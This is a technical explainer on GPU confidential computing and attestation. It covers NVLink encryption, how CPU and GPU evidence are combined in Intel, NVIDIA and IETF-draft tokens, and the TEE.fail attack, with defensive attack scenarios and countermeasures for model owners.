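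For Hopper, NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted and chose to trust it. In this mode, called Protected PCIe (PPCIE), one VM gets the whole board, with eight GPUs and four NVSwitches. The VM still encrypts its traffic with each GPU, but the GPUs exchange plaintext with each other. Since the switches handle that plaintext, they have to attest too.

An attacker who could tap NVLink or control a switch could read the intermediate results and, as Gu and colleagues point out, tamper with them. If the serving software loads weights into one GPU and copies them to the others, the attacker could read those weights directly. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose this data, but adds that equipment for decoding NVLink is probably hard to get because the protocol is proprietary. That makes an attack harder, but it protects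 the data less than encryption would.

Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic, and up to eight of them can share one VM. Someone watching the links should see only ciphertext and the timing and volume of the traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur do not describe how the GPUs agree on the link keys, or whether the switches hold any. The benchmark found that Blackwell's confidential mode blocks multicast, in which a switch copies one message to several GPUs. This hints that each pair of GPUs may have its own key, because only one receiver could then decrypt the copies. If the switches have no keys, the owner doesn't have to trust them with the data.

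| Arrangement | VM to GPU | GPU to GPU | Devices that attest besides the CPU | What an attacker on NVLink could learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Hopper GPU per VM | Encrypted | Not used | The GPU | Nothing, as there is no traffic |
| Hopper in PPCIE mode | Encrypted | Plaintext | Eight GPUs and four switches | Intermediate results, and any weights the GPUs copy to each other |
| Several Blackwell GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted | Every GPU; Intel's sample token has no claims about switches | Timing and volume |

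Encryption reduces performance less on Blackwell than NVIDIA's choice for Hopper might suggest. The benchmark compared confidential and ordinary runs of MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, and measured a performance loss of about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13% because the GPUs exchange much more data. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight on this model, so an owner who can accept slightly lower throughput could halve the number of GPUs to attest.

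### How the switches attest

NVIDIA supplies a separate verifier for PPCIE mode, which runs inside the VM. NVIDIA's *Architecture* page for it lists the checks in order:

1. Count the GPUs and switches, and check that each one is set up for confidential computing.
2. Collect the GPUs' evidence and verify it, either locally or through NRAS.
3. If the GPUs pass, do the same for the switches.
4. Check that the devices are connected in the expected configuration.
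5. Put the GPUs in the ready state.

NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a successful run. The tool finds eight GPUs and four switches, and uses one nonce for all the GPUs and another for all the switches. The table at the end lists the status of the GPU, switch and topology checks as "SUCCESS". The user can't change the built-in policy files, so an owner who wants stricter rules, such as a minimum firmware version, has to add a separate check.

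NVIDIA does not explain how the topology check in step 4 works. The tool could compare the optional lists of switch identifiers in the eight GPUs' claims with those of the four attested switches. The check runs in the guest, so the CPU's measurement has to cover the tool, as it must for any verifier that runs there.

Services that accept the evidence have to support this arrangement too. Google Cloud's attestation interface has a separate evidence type for eight Hopper GPUs with four switches.

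### Whole racks and the Rubin generation

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends NVLink across a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. At its launch in January 2026, an NVIDIA executive called it the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment", according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. VentureBeat reported that the platform encrypts every bus and the entire NVLink network. It has since entered production, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and nine other companies as adopters of NVIDIA's confidential computing.

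NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the rack as one security domain that includes the GPUs, CPUs and interconnects. It doesn't list the devices that sign evidence or explain how an owner can tell that 72 GPU reports come from the same rack. The CPU evidence also changes, because Vera is NVIDIA's own processor and the owner can't use a TDX quote or an SEV-SNP report for it.

Verifying the switches in a rack takes more evidence than verifying those on a Hopper board. NVIDIA lists five attesting parts for a switch tray, a unit that holds NVSwitch chips and has its own CPU and operating system. Four of them use SPDM to report on the firmware of the management controller, the CPU, the NVSwitch and a programmable chip. The fifth is a TPM, a security chip that records what a computer boots. It signs a statement about the operating system's boot loaders and firmware settings.

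Rubin customers don't necessarily use a confidential VM. On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets AI developers run sensitive models on dedicated servers at outside providers (Sina, *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据*, 2026). The developer itself operates and verifies the machine, as in Microsoft's Vera Rubin preview.

NVIDIA lists Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, but no rack-scale system, for confidential containers, which run inside confidential VMs. The *Release Notes* for version 1.1.0 of NVIDIA's confidential container design add the eight-GPU HGX B300, a later Blackwell board. An owner who wants a TDX or SEV-SNP machine should therefore plan for a single server with up to eight GPUs.

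### One request for up to eight GPUs

Intel accepts evidence from up to eight GPUs in a single attestation request, which lists each GPU's report and certificates. The resulting token has a separate set of claims for each GPU, under labels such as "GPU-0" and "GPU-1", and one overall true-or-false result, `x-nvidia-overall-att-result`.

If $r_i$ is the result for GPU $i$, the overall result is in effect

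$$R = r_1 \land r_2 \land \dots \land r_n$$

where $\land$ means "and", and $n$ is the number of reports in the request. A single failure makes $R$ false. Intel recommends it as the main field for a policy to check, and it is convenient for that purpose, but it covers only the GPUs in the list. The result for one good GPU is the same as for eight, and the token has no claim for the number of GPUs attached to the VM.

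The overall result doesn't show that the GPUs are connected to each other. NRAS checks each report against the manifests for that GPU, so eight valid GPUs in eight different servers could produce the same result as eight on one board. Labels such as "GPU-3" can't rule this out, because they identify entries in the token, not chips.

Intel's client software normally builds the list itself. The C version stops with an error if it finds a GPU it doesn't support. Intel describes the Go version as collecting evidence from every supported GPU, but doesn't mention an error for the others. An owner should test whether either version leaves unsupported GPUs off the list. With the limit of eight GPUs per request, a system with seventy-two would need at least nine requests. Each would return its own overall result, and the owner would have to make sure that all of them arrived.

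### Seven GPUs attested, one left out

Suppose the model owner rents a VM with eight B200s, numbered 0 to 7, and splits the model across all of them. GPU 7 has old firmware with a known flaw. To tolerate hardware faults, the attestation script in the guest leaves out any GPU that doesn't return a report within ten seconds.

The host delays the messages to GPU 7 until the time runs out. The script submits seven reports, all seven pass, and the overall result is true. The owner's policy checks only that result, so the owner's key service releases the key. The host then stops interfering. The serving software counts the GPUs itself, finds eight, and loads an eighth of the weights onto GPU 7.

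The flaw could expose more than that eighth. Under tensor parallelism, GPU 7 also receives the sum $y$ at each layer, so an attacker who exploits the flaw could read intermediate results for every user's request. NVLink encryption doesn't prevent this, because GPU 7 is an intended receiver and decrypts the data.

The ready state would probably not stop it either, because NVIDIA's function for setting that state takes no GPU identifier and so appears to make all the GPUs ready at once.

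Three further conditions would catch the omission and the obvious ways to hide it. Let $u_i$ be the unique identifier (`ueid`) in report $i$, and $S_i$ the set of switches that GPU $i$ is connected to. The owner requires

$$n = 8, \qquad |\{u_1, \dots, u_n\}| = 8, \qquad S_1 = S_2 = \dots = S_8$$

The expected number of GPUs, 8, has to come from the owner's policy. If the guest supplied it by counting the devices it can see, the host could lower it by hiding a GPU during the count.

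Each condition catches a different list of reports:

| Reports submitted | Overall result | Eight reports? | Eight different identifiers? | Same switches? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs 0 to 6 | True | No | No | Yes |
| GPUs 0 to 6, with GPU 3 twice | True, unless the verifier rejects duplicates | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPUs 0 to 6, and a good GPU from another server | True | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPUs 0 to 7, with acceptable firmware on GPU 7 | True | Yes | Yes | Yes |

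The owner can use Intel's token to check the number of GPUs and their identifiers. The topology is harder to check, because Intel's sample for Blackwell doesn't include the optional list of switches and NVIDIA's PPCIE tool checks topology only on Hopper. On Blackwell, the measured guest software would have to examine the connections itself and report the result.

Meeting all three conditions doesn't show that the VM uses these eight GPUs, because a complete set from another server would also meet them. The guest also has to compare the identifiers of the GPUs it is about to use with those in the token, and refuse to load the model if they differ. In this example, that comparison alone would have exposed GPU 7.

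NVIDIA's instructions for confidential containers require every GPU on a host to be in confidential mode and assigned to the same VM. This helps an honest operator avoid the problem, but a dishonest one can ignore the instructions, so the owner still has to check.

### Do GPUs keep released secrets to themselves?

The draft token format by Kostal and colleagues for TDX machines on Azure covers VMs with one or more GPUs. It makes the strong assumption that each GPU keeps any secrets the relying party releases inside its own protected environment, and that the GPUs are not allowed to share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink.

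Whether the assumption holds for a real model server depends on what counts as a secret. If only the decryption key counts, the assumption holds, because the VM can decrypt the weights without giving the key to a GPU. If the weights also count, it can still hold under tensor parallelism, provided the VM sends each GPU its slice over PCIe and the slice stays on that GPU. But the draft refers to confidential data in general, which would include the intermediate results. Under that reading, tensor parallelism breaks the assumption, because the GPUs exchange these results at every layer.

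The Blackwell benchmark shows that large models usually run on several GPUs that exchange data. It served MiniMax-M2.7 with tensor parallelism across four and eight GPUs, and the performance loss grew with the encrypted traffic between them. It ran Qwen3.5 with expert parallelism, which reduces that traffic but still sends intermediate results between GPUs. Only a model small enough for one GPU avoids this traffic. For example, a server could run a separate copy of Qwen3-8B, whose weights take up about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, on each of eight GPUs without exchanging data between them.

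The assumption is therefore too strict for the models with the most valuable weights. On Blackwell it may also be unnecessary, because the GPUs can share data over encrypted links without exposing it to the host, as long as every GPU that receives the data has passed attestation. The draft's only sample token covers one GPU, so it doesn't show how a verifier would report on links between GPUs. An owner who receives a token in this format for a split model should treat those links as unchecked and ask for separate evidence that NVLink encryption is on for Blackwell, or that all four switches have passed attestation for Hopper.

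## How are CPU and GPU evidence combined into one result?

The model owner has to make one decision, whether to send the key, using evidence that two chips signed separately. A verifier can put both sets of evidence into one signed token without establishing that the chips work together, so the owner needs to know how the guest and the verifier joined them. There are four main methods, listed here from weakest to strongest:

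| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two reports side by side | A good VM and a good GPU existed at some time | When each chip signed, and whether the two are connected |
| One nonce in both reports | Both chips signed after the owner created the nonce | Whether the chips are in the same machine |
| A hash of the GPU evidence and a public key in the CPU's report data | Software in the attested VM committed to this GPU evidence and this key | Where the software got the GPU evidence |
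| Measured guest software that checks the GPU and its session | The VM sends its data to the GPU it checked, if the software is sound | Flaws in that software, and forged CPU reports |

If the CPU and GPU reports are simply placed side by side, the host can present a report it saved months ago. A shared nonce prevents this, but both chips sign any nonce they receive, so the operator can forward the nonce to any number of machines.

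With the hash, the CPU's report commits to one particular GPU report, but the GPU's report still contains nothing about the VM. A measured check shows that software in the VM compared the GPU's evidence with the device it was using, which neither report shows. A careful design uses the nonce, the hash and the measured check together, so that the owner also receives the evidence the guest checked.

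### Committing to the GPU evidence in the CPU's report

The 64 bytes of report data are too few for a GPU report, which has 64 measurement records. Asad and colleagues describe the usual solution for large commitments. The guest writes everything it wants to commit to in a document, puts the document's hash in the report data, and sends the document separately. For a VM with a GPU, the guest can compute

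$$\text{report data} = \mathrm{SHA512}\big(n \,\|\, pk \,\|\, \mathrm{SHA384}(E)\big)$$

where $n$ is the owner's nonce, $pk$ is a public key whose private half stays in the VM, $E$ is the GPU's signed report with its certificates, and $\|$ means "joined end to end".

On the rented server with one H100, the procedure goes as follows. The digests are invented and shortened.

1. The owner sends the guest a 32-byte nonce, $n$.
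2. The guest creates a key pair with a 32-byte public key, $pk$.
3. The guest requests a GPU report with $n$ as its nonce. The SHA-384 digest of the evidence is 48 bytes long and begins `c41f`.
4. The guest joins the three values, which gives 32 + 32 + 48 = 112 bytes. SHA-512 reduces them to 64 bytes, beginning `9b07`, which exactly fill the report data.
5. The CPU signs a report containing `9b07…`. The guest sends this report to the owner together with $E$ and $pk$.
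6. The owner hashes $E$, joins the digest to its own copy of $n$ and the $pk$ it received, hashes again, and compares the result with `9b07…`. It then verifies both reports in the usual way and checks that the GPU's report contains $n$.

The guest has to collect the GPU's evidence before the CPU's because the CPU report includes a hash of the GPU evidence. If the host replaces $E$ with another GPU's report on the way to the owner, the digest no longer begins with `c41f`, and the final comparison fails. The comparison also fails if the host substitutes its own public key to intercept the model key, or replays yesterday's reports.

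The fixed lengths matter too, because with variable-length fields, two different sets of values could join into the same string of bytes and produce the same hash. A design with variable-length fields needs a format that marks where each field starts.

With several GPUs, $E$ can contain all their reports. The host then can't remove GPU 7's report in transit undetected. But if the guest's script failed to collect that report in the first place, the hash is still valid and covers only the other seven reports.

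Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026) describe a working system of this kind in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*. Their company, Manifold Labs, runs the Targon network, which rents out machines belonging to anonymous hardware providers. About every 72 minutes, software in each VM attests the GPUs with NVIDIA's tools and puts a commitment to the result in the user data of a TDX quote. A key broker has Intel verify the quote, then compares the TDX measurements with the expected ones and validates the GPU report. Only a VM that passes these checks can receive work.

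According to the paper, the GPU report itself goes into the user data field. The report wouldn't fit in the field's 64 bytes, so the field most likely contains a hash of it. Patidar and colleagues also write that the broker releases the key for the VM's disk earlier, at boot, after checking only the TDX measurements. This order is reasonable for a disk that holds the operating system. An owner who stored model weights there would have to rely on the guest not to load them onto the GPU before the later check.

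### Why a matching hash doesn't prove one machine

Suppose the operator again has two servers. The first runs the confidential VM with a GPU in ordinary mode, and the second has a good H100 in confidential mode. This time the VM's attestation program accepts GPU evidence from a network address, and the operator gives it the second server's address.

The program sends $n$ to the second server, receives genuine evidence $E$, hashes it with $n$ and $pk$, and obtains a CPU report. All the owner's comparisons succeed, so the owner sends the model key, and the VM loads the weights onto the unprotected GPU in its own server.

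The owner cannot detect this problem from $n$, $pk$, $E$ and the CPU report alone, because a VM attached to the good H100 could have produced exactly the same four values. The software measurement inside the CPU report can help if the owner also knows that the measured program takes evidence only from the GPU it uses.

Legitimate programs can also accept remote evidence. When the GPU server in a composite attestation is remote, Intel requires the GPU driver to run on that server, so the driver, which holds the GPU's session keys, is outside the VM that the TDX quote describes. The documentation for the Go version of Intel's client, Intel (2025), also lists an interface for getting evidence from a remote GPU attester. An owner who finds Intel's official client in a measured image therefore still has to check how the image configures it.

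### The argument the owner relies on

Whichever method the owner uses, sending the key is safe only if the following argument holds:

1. The CPU report is genuine.
2. The guest software measured in that report is sound.
3. That software checks the GPU and the session, and sends secrets only through that session.
4. Therefore, the owner's secrets reach only that VM and the GPU it checked.

The first premise fails if an attacker has a CPU signing key. The attacker can then forge a report with the right measurement and any report data, without running a confidential VM. A genuine GPU report doesn't expose the forgery, because an attacker with a real GPU can obtain one. Physical attacks such as TEE.fail (2025), which *C8s* places outside its threat model, make a valid signature weaker evidence for this premise than it appears.

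The second premise requires the most work from the owner, who has to match the digest signed by the CPU to a build they have examined. The build must resist attacks through the network and through the shared memory that the host can write to. The digest describes the VM at launch, so the owner also has to assume that nobody has broken into it since.

A nonce or a hash can't supply the third premise. The software has to verify the GPU's report, confirm that the attested GPU holds the other copy of the session keys, and stop if either check fails. On an H100, it's unclear from public sources whether the ordinary certificate check covers the session, so the guest should compare the certificates itself. With TDISP, the CPU's security firmware does much of this work, but the guest still decides whether to accept the device.

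If all three premises hold, the owner doesn't strictly need to see the GPU's evidence. COCOON works this way, since its measured VM finishes booting only if the GPU is acceptable. Sending the evidence as well allows a second check outside the VM. This adds little protection against a dishonest guest, though, because the guest could send evidence from a GPU it doesn't use.

### Intel Trust Authority's composite token

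Intel's service combines the two sets of evidence without the hash just described. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, in *Seamless Attestation of Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs*, set out the original design in 2023:

1. Intel's client software in the VM requests a signed nonce from Intel's service.
2. The client passes this nonce to the GPU driver, receives the GPU's report, and also collects a TDX quote.
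3. The client sends both to Intel's service, which returns one signed token with the TDX claims and NRAS's token for the GPU embedded in it.

Users could also collect two separate tokens. Yeluri and colleagues recommended the combined token because it needs only one call, not because it proves more about the connection between the VM and the GPU.

Intel's current documentation describes no check of that connection. For an ordinary TDX machine, Intel gives the report data as

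$$\text{report data} = \mathrm{SHA512}(\text{nonce} \,\|\, \text{user data})$$

The service requires this hash when it verifies the quote, but by default the hash doesn't include GPU evidence. The client collects that evidence separately, in a structure with separate fields for the GPU's nonce and Intel's. The CPU and GPU evidence therefore share a nonce at most, and the documentation doesn't describe Intel checking that the GPU's nonce came from the one in the quote.

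The sample composite token doesn't settle this either. Its TDX section has the placeholder nonce "aaaaa", while its GPU entries have a 32-byte value. Software could derive one from the other with a hash, but the sample doesn't show whether this happens. Intel classifies the GPU nonce as informational and advises customers not to use it in their policies.

The token contains a SHA-256 digest for each GPU. According to NVIDIA's claims reference, each digest covers the detailed claims about that GPU. The digests link NVIDIA's overall verdict to those claims, not to the VM.

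A customer can add the missing commitment by putting $\mathrm{SHA384}(E)$ in the user data. Intel's token contains claims, not the original GPU report, so the guest also has to send $E$ to the owner, who recomputes the hash. On Azure this takes two steps because the paravisor, Microsoft's software beneath the guest, produces the data that the quote covers. The client puts a SHA-512 hash of the nonce and user data in the paravisor's runtime data, and the TDX report data contains a SHA-256 hash of that runtime data. The owner has to verify both hashes.

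Intel issues no token when NRAS is unavailable, but it can issue a signed one when NRAS reports that a GPU has failed. In one of Intel's samples, the first GPU passes, the second has `measres` set to "comparison-fail", and the overall GPU result is false.

A failed customer policy doesn't normally stop Intel from issuing a token either. The Go client has an option, `PolicyMustMatch`, that makes Intel withhold the token unless every policy matches, but it is off by default. The owner's key service should therefore never treat a valid Intel signature as a pass without reading the results.

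The overall GPU result doesn't cover the CPU either. In Intel's sample composite token, that result is true even though the TDX section lists the platform's status as "OutOfDate" and includes six Intel security advisories. Intel's example GPU policies don't check the TDX section, and Intel presents most of them as fragments to combine into a complete policy. An owner who copied only the policy for the overall GPU result would accept this token.

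### The draft from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA

The draft by Kostal and colleagues would let owners read composite tokens from different verifiers in the same way. Two versions were published in 2026, in May and July. The draft is an individual submission and doesn't represent IETF consensus.

The token has a separate section for each part of the machine:

| Section | Main contents |
|---|---|
| `tdx` | Measurements of the TDX module and VM, report data, debug settings, and the platform's security status |
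| `cvm_guest` | The guest's secure boot and debug settings, its operating system, and a public key for delivering secrets |
| `gpu_0`, with further sections for other GPUs | NVIDIA's findings on the signature, certificates and measurements, and the purpose of the check |

Each section has its own verdict and distinguishes between claims the verifier copied from the evidence and claims it added. In the `tdx` section, for example, the firmware's version number comes from the evidence, while the judgement that the platform is out of date comes from the verifier. An owner who disagrees with that judgement can assess the version number themselves.

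A TDX measurement alone provides little information about how the operating system started. Azure supplies that information through a virtual TPM, a TPM implemented in software. The guest section therefore adds a third set of evidence, which the verifier must also connect to the other two.

An overall status, `ear_status`, summarises the verdicts. The draft's definition still contains a note to its editors, with a preference for the lowest verdict among the parts:

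$$S = \min(s_{\text{tdx}},\ s_{\text{guest}},\ s_{\text{gpu}})$$

A second claim, `ear_all_submods_bound`, records whether all the parts are "provably bound to each other". It can be "true", "false" or "unknown", and the verifier may leave it out. The owner needs this claim most, because three good verdicts give a good overall status even if the parts are in different machines.

The `ear_nvidia_purpose` claim separates checks for a confidential VM from routine infrastructure checks. The sample sets it to "CC-Bounce-Buffer", and Kostal and colleagues mention "CC-TDISP" as another possible purpose, so the claim could also show how the VM reaches the GPU. The draft doesn't connect either purpose to a particular test of binding.

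The draft follows an all-or-nothing rule. A relying party should release secrets only if the verifier has established that every part is trusted and that all the parts are bound. If $B$ is the binding claim, the owner's condition is

$$S = \text{affirming} \quad\text{and}\quad B = \text{true}$$

where "affirming" is the format's positive verdict. A missing or "unknown" binding claim should therefore stop the release, although the draft makes the claim optional.

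The draft names this claim but gives no procedure for establishing it. It doesn't require the TDX report data to contain a hash of the GPU's evidence, and says only that this field can hold a nonce, a key or a hash. One verifier could set the claim to "true" because the nonces match, while another might first check a hash and confirm that it recognises the guest software as software that tests the GPU's session. Both tokens would look the same to the owner, even though the first wouldn't rule out the CPU and GPU being in separate machines.

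This may be partly because the draft standardises results, whereas binding depends on what the guest puts into the evidence. Slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, describe a separate format for evidence from GPUs and other devices assigned to a confidential VM, and suggest that a lead attester should specify how the parts fit together. Until such a format exists and verifiers follow it, an owner has to find out what tests each verifier performs before setting the claim to "true".

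### Reading the draft's sample token

The draft's sample token has an overall status of "affirming" and a binding claim of "true" at the top, but the sections below are less reassuring.

In the `tdx` section, the platform's status is "OutOfDate", with two Intel security advisories, but the section's verdict is still "affirming". The GPU section is also "affirming", despite the unmatched fuse and microcode measurements. Taking the lowest of the three verdicts doesn't reveal these problems, because all three are positive. If a lenient policy accepts an outdated platform in one section, the overall status doesn't show this.

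A reader also can't confirm the binding from the sample. The GPU section has one nonce, and the guest section has an unrelated one made of text and a date. The nonce at the top of the token differs from both, but that alone isn't a fault, because this nonce shows the freshness of the verifier's answer rather than of the evidence. The sample doesn't use the draft's optional field for a nonce shared by all parts. It includes the full TDX report data, but not the values that the guest hashed to produce it.

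Besides the mismatched GPU names, two other details suggest that Kostal and colleagues put the sample together by hand. Its issue date is October 2022, more than three years before it becomes valid in December 2025, and two copies of the guest's public key have the same name but different values. The sample therefore isn't evidence that Azure accepts outdated machines or sets the binding claim carelessly.

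The sample shows which combinations the format allows, and developers often start from samples. An owner using this format should add conditions on the platform's status and on unmatched GPU measurements, and should limit how long a result stays valid. The sample is valid for eight hours, compared with five minutes for Intel's composite sample. According to the draft, a result describes the machine only at the time the evidence was collected.

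### Trustee, EnclaveX and C8s

Trustee, the attestation framework of the Confidential Containers project, uses a hash to tie the GPU's evidence to the CPU's. Its client in the guest looks for attached confidential devices and treats one of them, normally the CPU, as primary. It collects evidence from the others first and includes a hash of that evidence in the CPU's report data, which also covers a nonce and the guest's public key. The verifier can then detect whether anyone has removed or replaced the GPU's evidence in transit.

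NVIDIA divides Trustee into a key broker that talks to the guest, an attestation service that checks evidence, and a service that supplies reference values. The broker splits the combined evidence, and the result contains a verdict for each device. An installation that follows NVIDIA's instructions uses NRAS to check the GPU's evidence by default. An owner who runs Trustee to avoid relying on NVIDIA's verdict must change that setting.

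*EnclaveX* relies more on measured guest software. The CPU's measurements of the VM at boot include a special kernel module, which has the driver attest the GPU. The system then sends the VM's and GPU's reports to an attestation service, which also runs in a TEE. If the reports satisfy the owner's policy, the service gives the module a signing key. The module hashes the AI application, signs the hash and sends it to the service, which only then releases the application's secrets. This extends the owner's check from the VM to one program inside it, so an administrator who can log in to the VM doesn't automatically get the secrets.

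The *EnclaveX* design supports the third premise because measured code starts the GPU check, but it doesn't include a comparison between the GPU's report and its encrypted session. The published test covers less of the argument than the design does. It used a pre-production Intel machine whose quotes the standard library couldn't verify, so the researchers skipped quote verification. They also skipped H200 measurements that Trustee didn't recognise and installed the module's signing key by hand. Attesting the VM and GPU took 1.16 seconds on average over 100 runs, and checking the application added about 0.015 seconds. These timings show that the application check is fast, but they aren't evidence that the chain is secure.

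*C8s* includes GPU evidence in what it calls a combined attestation report for each server. A certificate service checks the report and issues certificates to the workloads that pass. *C8s* also says the VM's launch measurement attests the GPU. This can't be literally true for SEV-SNP or TDX, because that measurement covers the VM's initial contents and is complete before the driver contacts the GPU. The combined report must therefore bundle separate CPU and GPU evidence, and the design doesn't specify how the CPU's signature covers the GPU evidence.

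*C8s* ties network connections to the attested VM by putting a digest of the workload's public key in the CPU report. It describes no corresponding digest of the GPU's key or session to link the VM to the GPU.

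## Can evidence be borrowed from a GPU in another machine?

Anyone who rents a confidential GPU can ask it for a signed report with a nonce of their choice and send that report anywhere. A relay presents such a report as if it came from a GPU in the local machine. The software in the VM protects its owner against this, and only the CPU's signature shows which software that is. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack in which they extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel server and then passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from another computer.

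### Relays against a sound guest

The operator of the rented server could leave the VM connected to the local GPU and replace only its report with one from a good GPU elsewhere. The borrowed report comes with the other GPU's certificate, so a guest that compares that certificate with the one from its handshake with the local GPU will reject the local GPU.

The operator could also forward the whole session, using a fake device in the server to pass every message between the driver and a remote GPU. The certificates would match, so the guest would know which GPU was receiving its data but couldn't tell that it was in another building. The operator still couldn't read the weights, because the fake device wouldn't have the session keys.

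| Software that answers the owner | What the operator does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sound guest | Substitutes another GPU's report | The guest sees the wrong certificate and refuses |
| Sound guest | Forwards the whole session to a remote GPU | The guest accepts, and only that GPU can decrypt the weights |
| Guest that accepts GPU reports from the network | Supplies a good GPU's report | The owner's checks pass, and the weights may go to an unprotected GPU |
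| Ordinary software with a stolen CPU signing key | Forges the CPU report and attaches any GPU's report | The owner's checks pass, and the operator can read everything |

The owner can avoid an unsound guest by examining the software before accepting its measurement, but that doesn't help against a forged CPU report.

### What TEE.fail achieved

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy) describes an attack that requires physical access to a server, control of its operating system kernel, and less than $1,000 of equipment. Earlier work had put the equipment cost at about $170,000. Anyone who owns a server already has physical access and kernel control, so at the lower price a single dishonest operator could afford the attack.

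The Intel server had the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's attestation gives. The researchers extracted a key from it that Intel certifies for that machine. They could then use the key on any computer, without a confidential VM, to sign TDX reports with any contents. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, mentions a forged report with nonsensical measurements that still verified as "UpToDate". A policy that compares measurements would have rejected that report, but the researchers could have written in the expected values instead.

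They then turned to dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running ordinary software containers in TDX VMs. They found they could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. With this and the forged TDX evidence, they passed NVIDIA's attestation for two applications that were running without any TEE protection. One application hosts Jupyter notebooks, which are interactive documents for writing and running code, and the other is a front end for a language model. A user who checked the evidence would have seen nothing wrong, while the operator could read the user's code or prompts.

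The CPU's root of trust failed. The borrowed GPU report was genuine, and nobody extracted a GPU key or forged an NVIDIA signature, but the report described a GPU that wasn't protecting the workload. Because NVIDIA's report doesn't identify a VM, it gave no independent protection once the CPU report was false. The attacker therefore only had to break the CPU's attestation, even though the evidence came from two manufacturers.

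The published result for AMD is narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a cryptographic library running inside an SEV-SNP VM on a Zen 5 processor, the newest AMD generation they tested. They didn't report extracting AMD's attestation key, so their work doesn't show that someone can forge an SEV-SNP report this way. A model owner is still at risk, because the key that decrypts the weights is also a secret in the VM's memory. On Intel, they also took an application's own key directly, without using the stolen attestation key. The application belonged to Secret Network, a blockchain, and its key gave access to the master key that all the network's nodes share.

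Encrypting the PCIe link with IDE would not have prevented any of this, because TEE.fail targets the connection between the CPU and its memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur present IDE as a safeguard against physical attacks on the PCIe link, and it does protect traffic between the CPU and the GPU.

### Would a better GPU report have helped?

If both reports included a hash of the session handshake, the owner could detect a host that had inserted itself between an honest guest and its GPU. This would not have stopped an attacker with a stolen CPU key, who could proceed as follows:

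1. The attacker rents a VM with a good GPU and, using a modified driver, opens a session with that GPU.
2. They request a report with the owner's nonce. The GPU signs it and includes the handshake hash, $h$.
3. They forge a CPU report with the measurement of the expected software, their own public key, and $h$.
4. The owner finds the same $h$ in both reports and encrypts the model key to the attacker's public key.

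The hashes match because the attacker was the other party in the handshake. The comparison shows that the GPU had a session with whoever wrote $h$ into the CPU report, but it doesn't show that this party was a confidential VM.

The GPU could require proof of that before opening a session. Only the GPU signs in NVIDIA's current handshake, so this would need new firmware and a way for the GPU to verify CPU evidence. Even then, an attacker could use the stolen key to sign the evidence the GPU required, and the GPU would accept the same forgery that the owner would.

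However, the attacker can't change the identifier in Intel's certificate that shows which server the stolen key came from, because only Intel can issue a certificate with a different one. Most of the proposed remedies use this identifier.

### Physical attacks and the vendors' threat model

Intel and AMD both responded on 28 October 2025, the day of the disclosure. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that the research extends earlier attacks on third-generation Xeon servers to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6, but says it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

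Neither company could do much for existing processors anyway. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated a microcode update can't change the memory encryption hardware, so they expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

The vendors exclude physical attacks because they assume that the server is in a data centre whose operator keeps attackers away from it. Chuang and colleagues reply that many applications use TEEs to avoid having to trust the operator. In a "permissionless" blockchain network, anyone can add a machine, wherever it is, by presenting valid attestation. Intel's and AMD's position is consistent with what they designed the chips to do, but users of such a network have nobody to provide the physical security that the design depends on.

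How much this matters to a model owner depends on who has the server. In a large cloud company's data centre, an attacker would have to bring in equipment, get past guards and access controls, install it on a live machine and retrieve the results. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that this is hard without leaving traces or involving people who might talk, although the attack itself takes only about 15 minutes. With an anonymous provider, such as those on the Targon network, the machine's owner may be the attacker and can work without witnesses.

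Choosing a reputable cloud isn't enough, because an attacker can steal a key from a server at home and use it to impersonate one in the cloud. In the survey's example, Google publishes the firmware that its confidential VMs start with, so someone could run it on their own TDX machine and, without a stolen key, get a report that looks the same as one from Google's data centre. At the time of the survey, Google didn't add its own signature to the evidence for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP VMs, although it was reportedly working on a link between the two. On Azure, each confidential VM has a virtual TPM with a certificate chain that leads to Microsoft, which identifies the cloud.

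### Lists of known processors

A few months before the disclosure, Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, had proposed that cloud providers publish the unique identifiers of their CPUs. Intel's name for this identifier is the Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), and it appears in the certificate that accompanies a TDX quote. If $c$ is the identifier in Intel's certificate and $L$ is the provider's list, the owner adds one condition to the usual checks:

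$$c \in L$$

A forged report fails this test if the signing key came from a server outside the list. The forger can write any measurement into the report, but the certificate still identifies the server from which they stole the key. To pass, they need a key from a listed server, and those servers should be in guarded buildings.

On AMD, the chip's identifier is a field in the SEV-SNP report, so a forger with an AMD signing key could fill in any value. The verifier must also check the field against AMD's certificate for that key.

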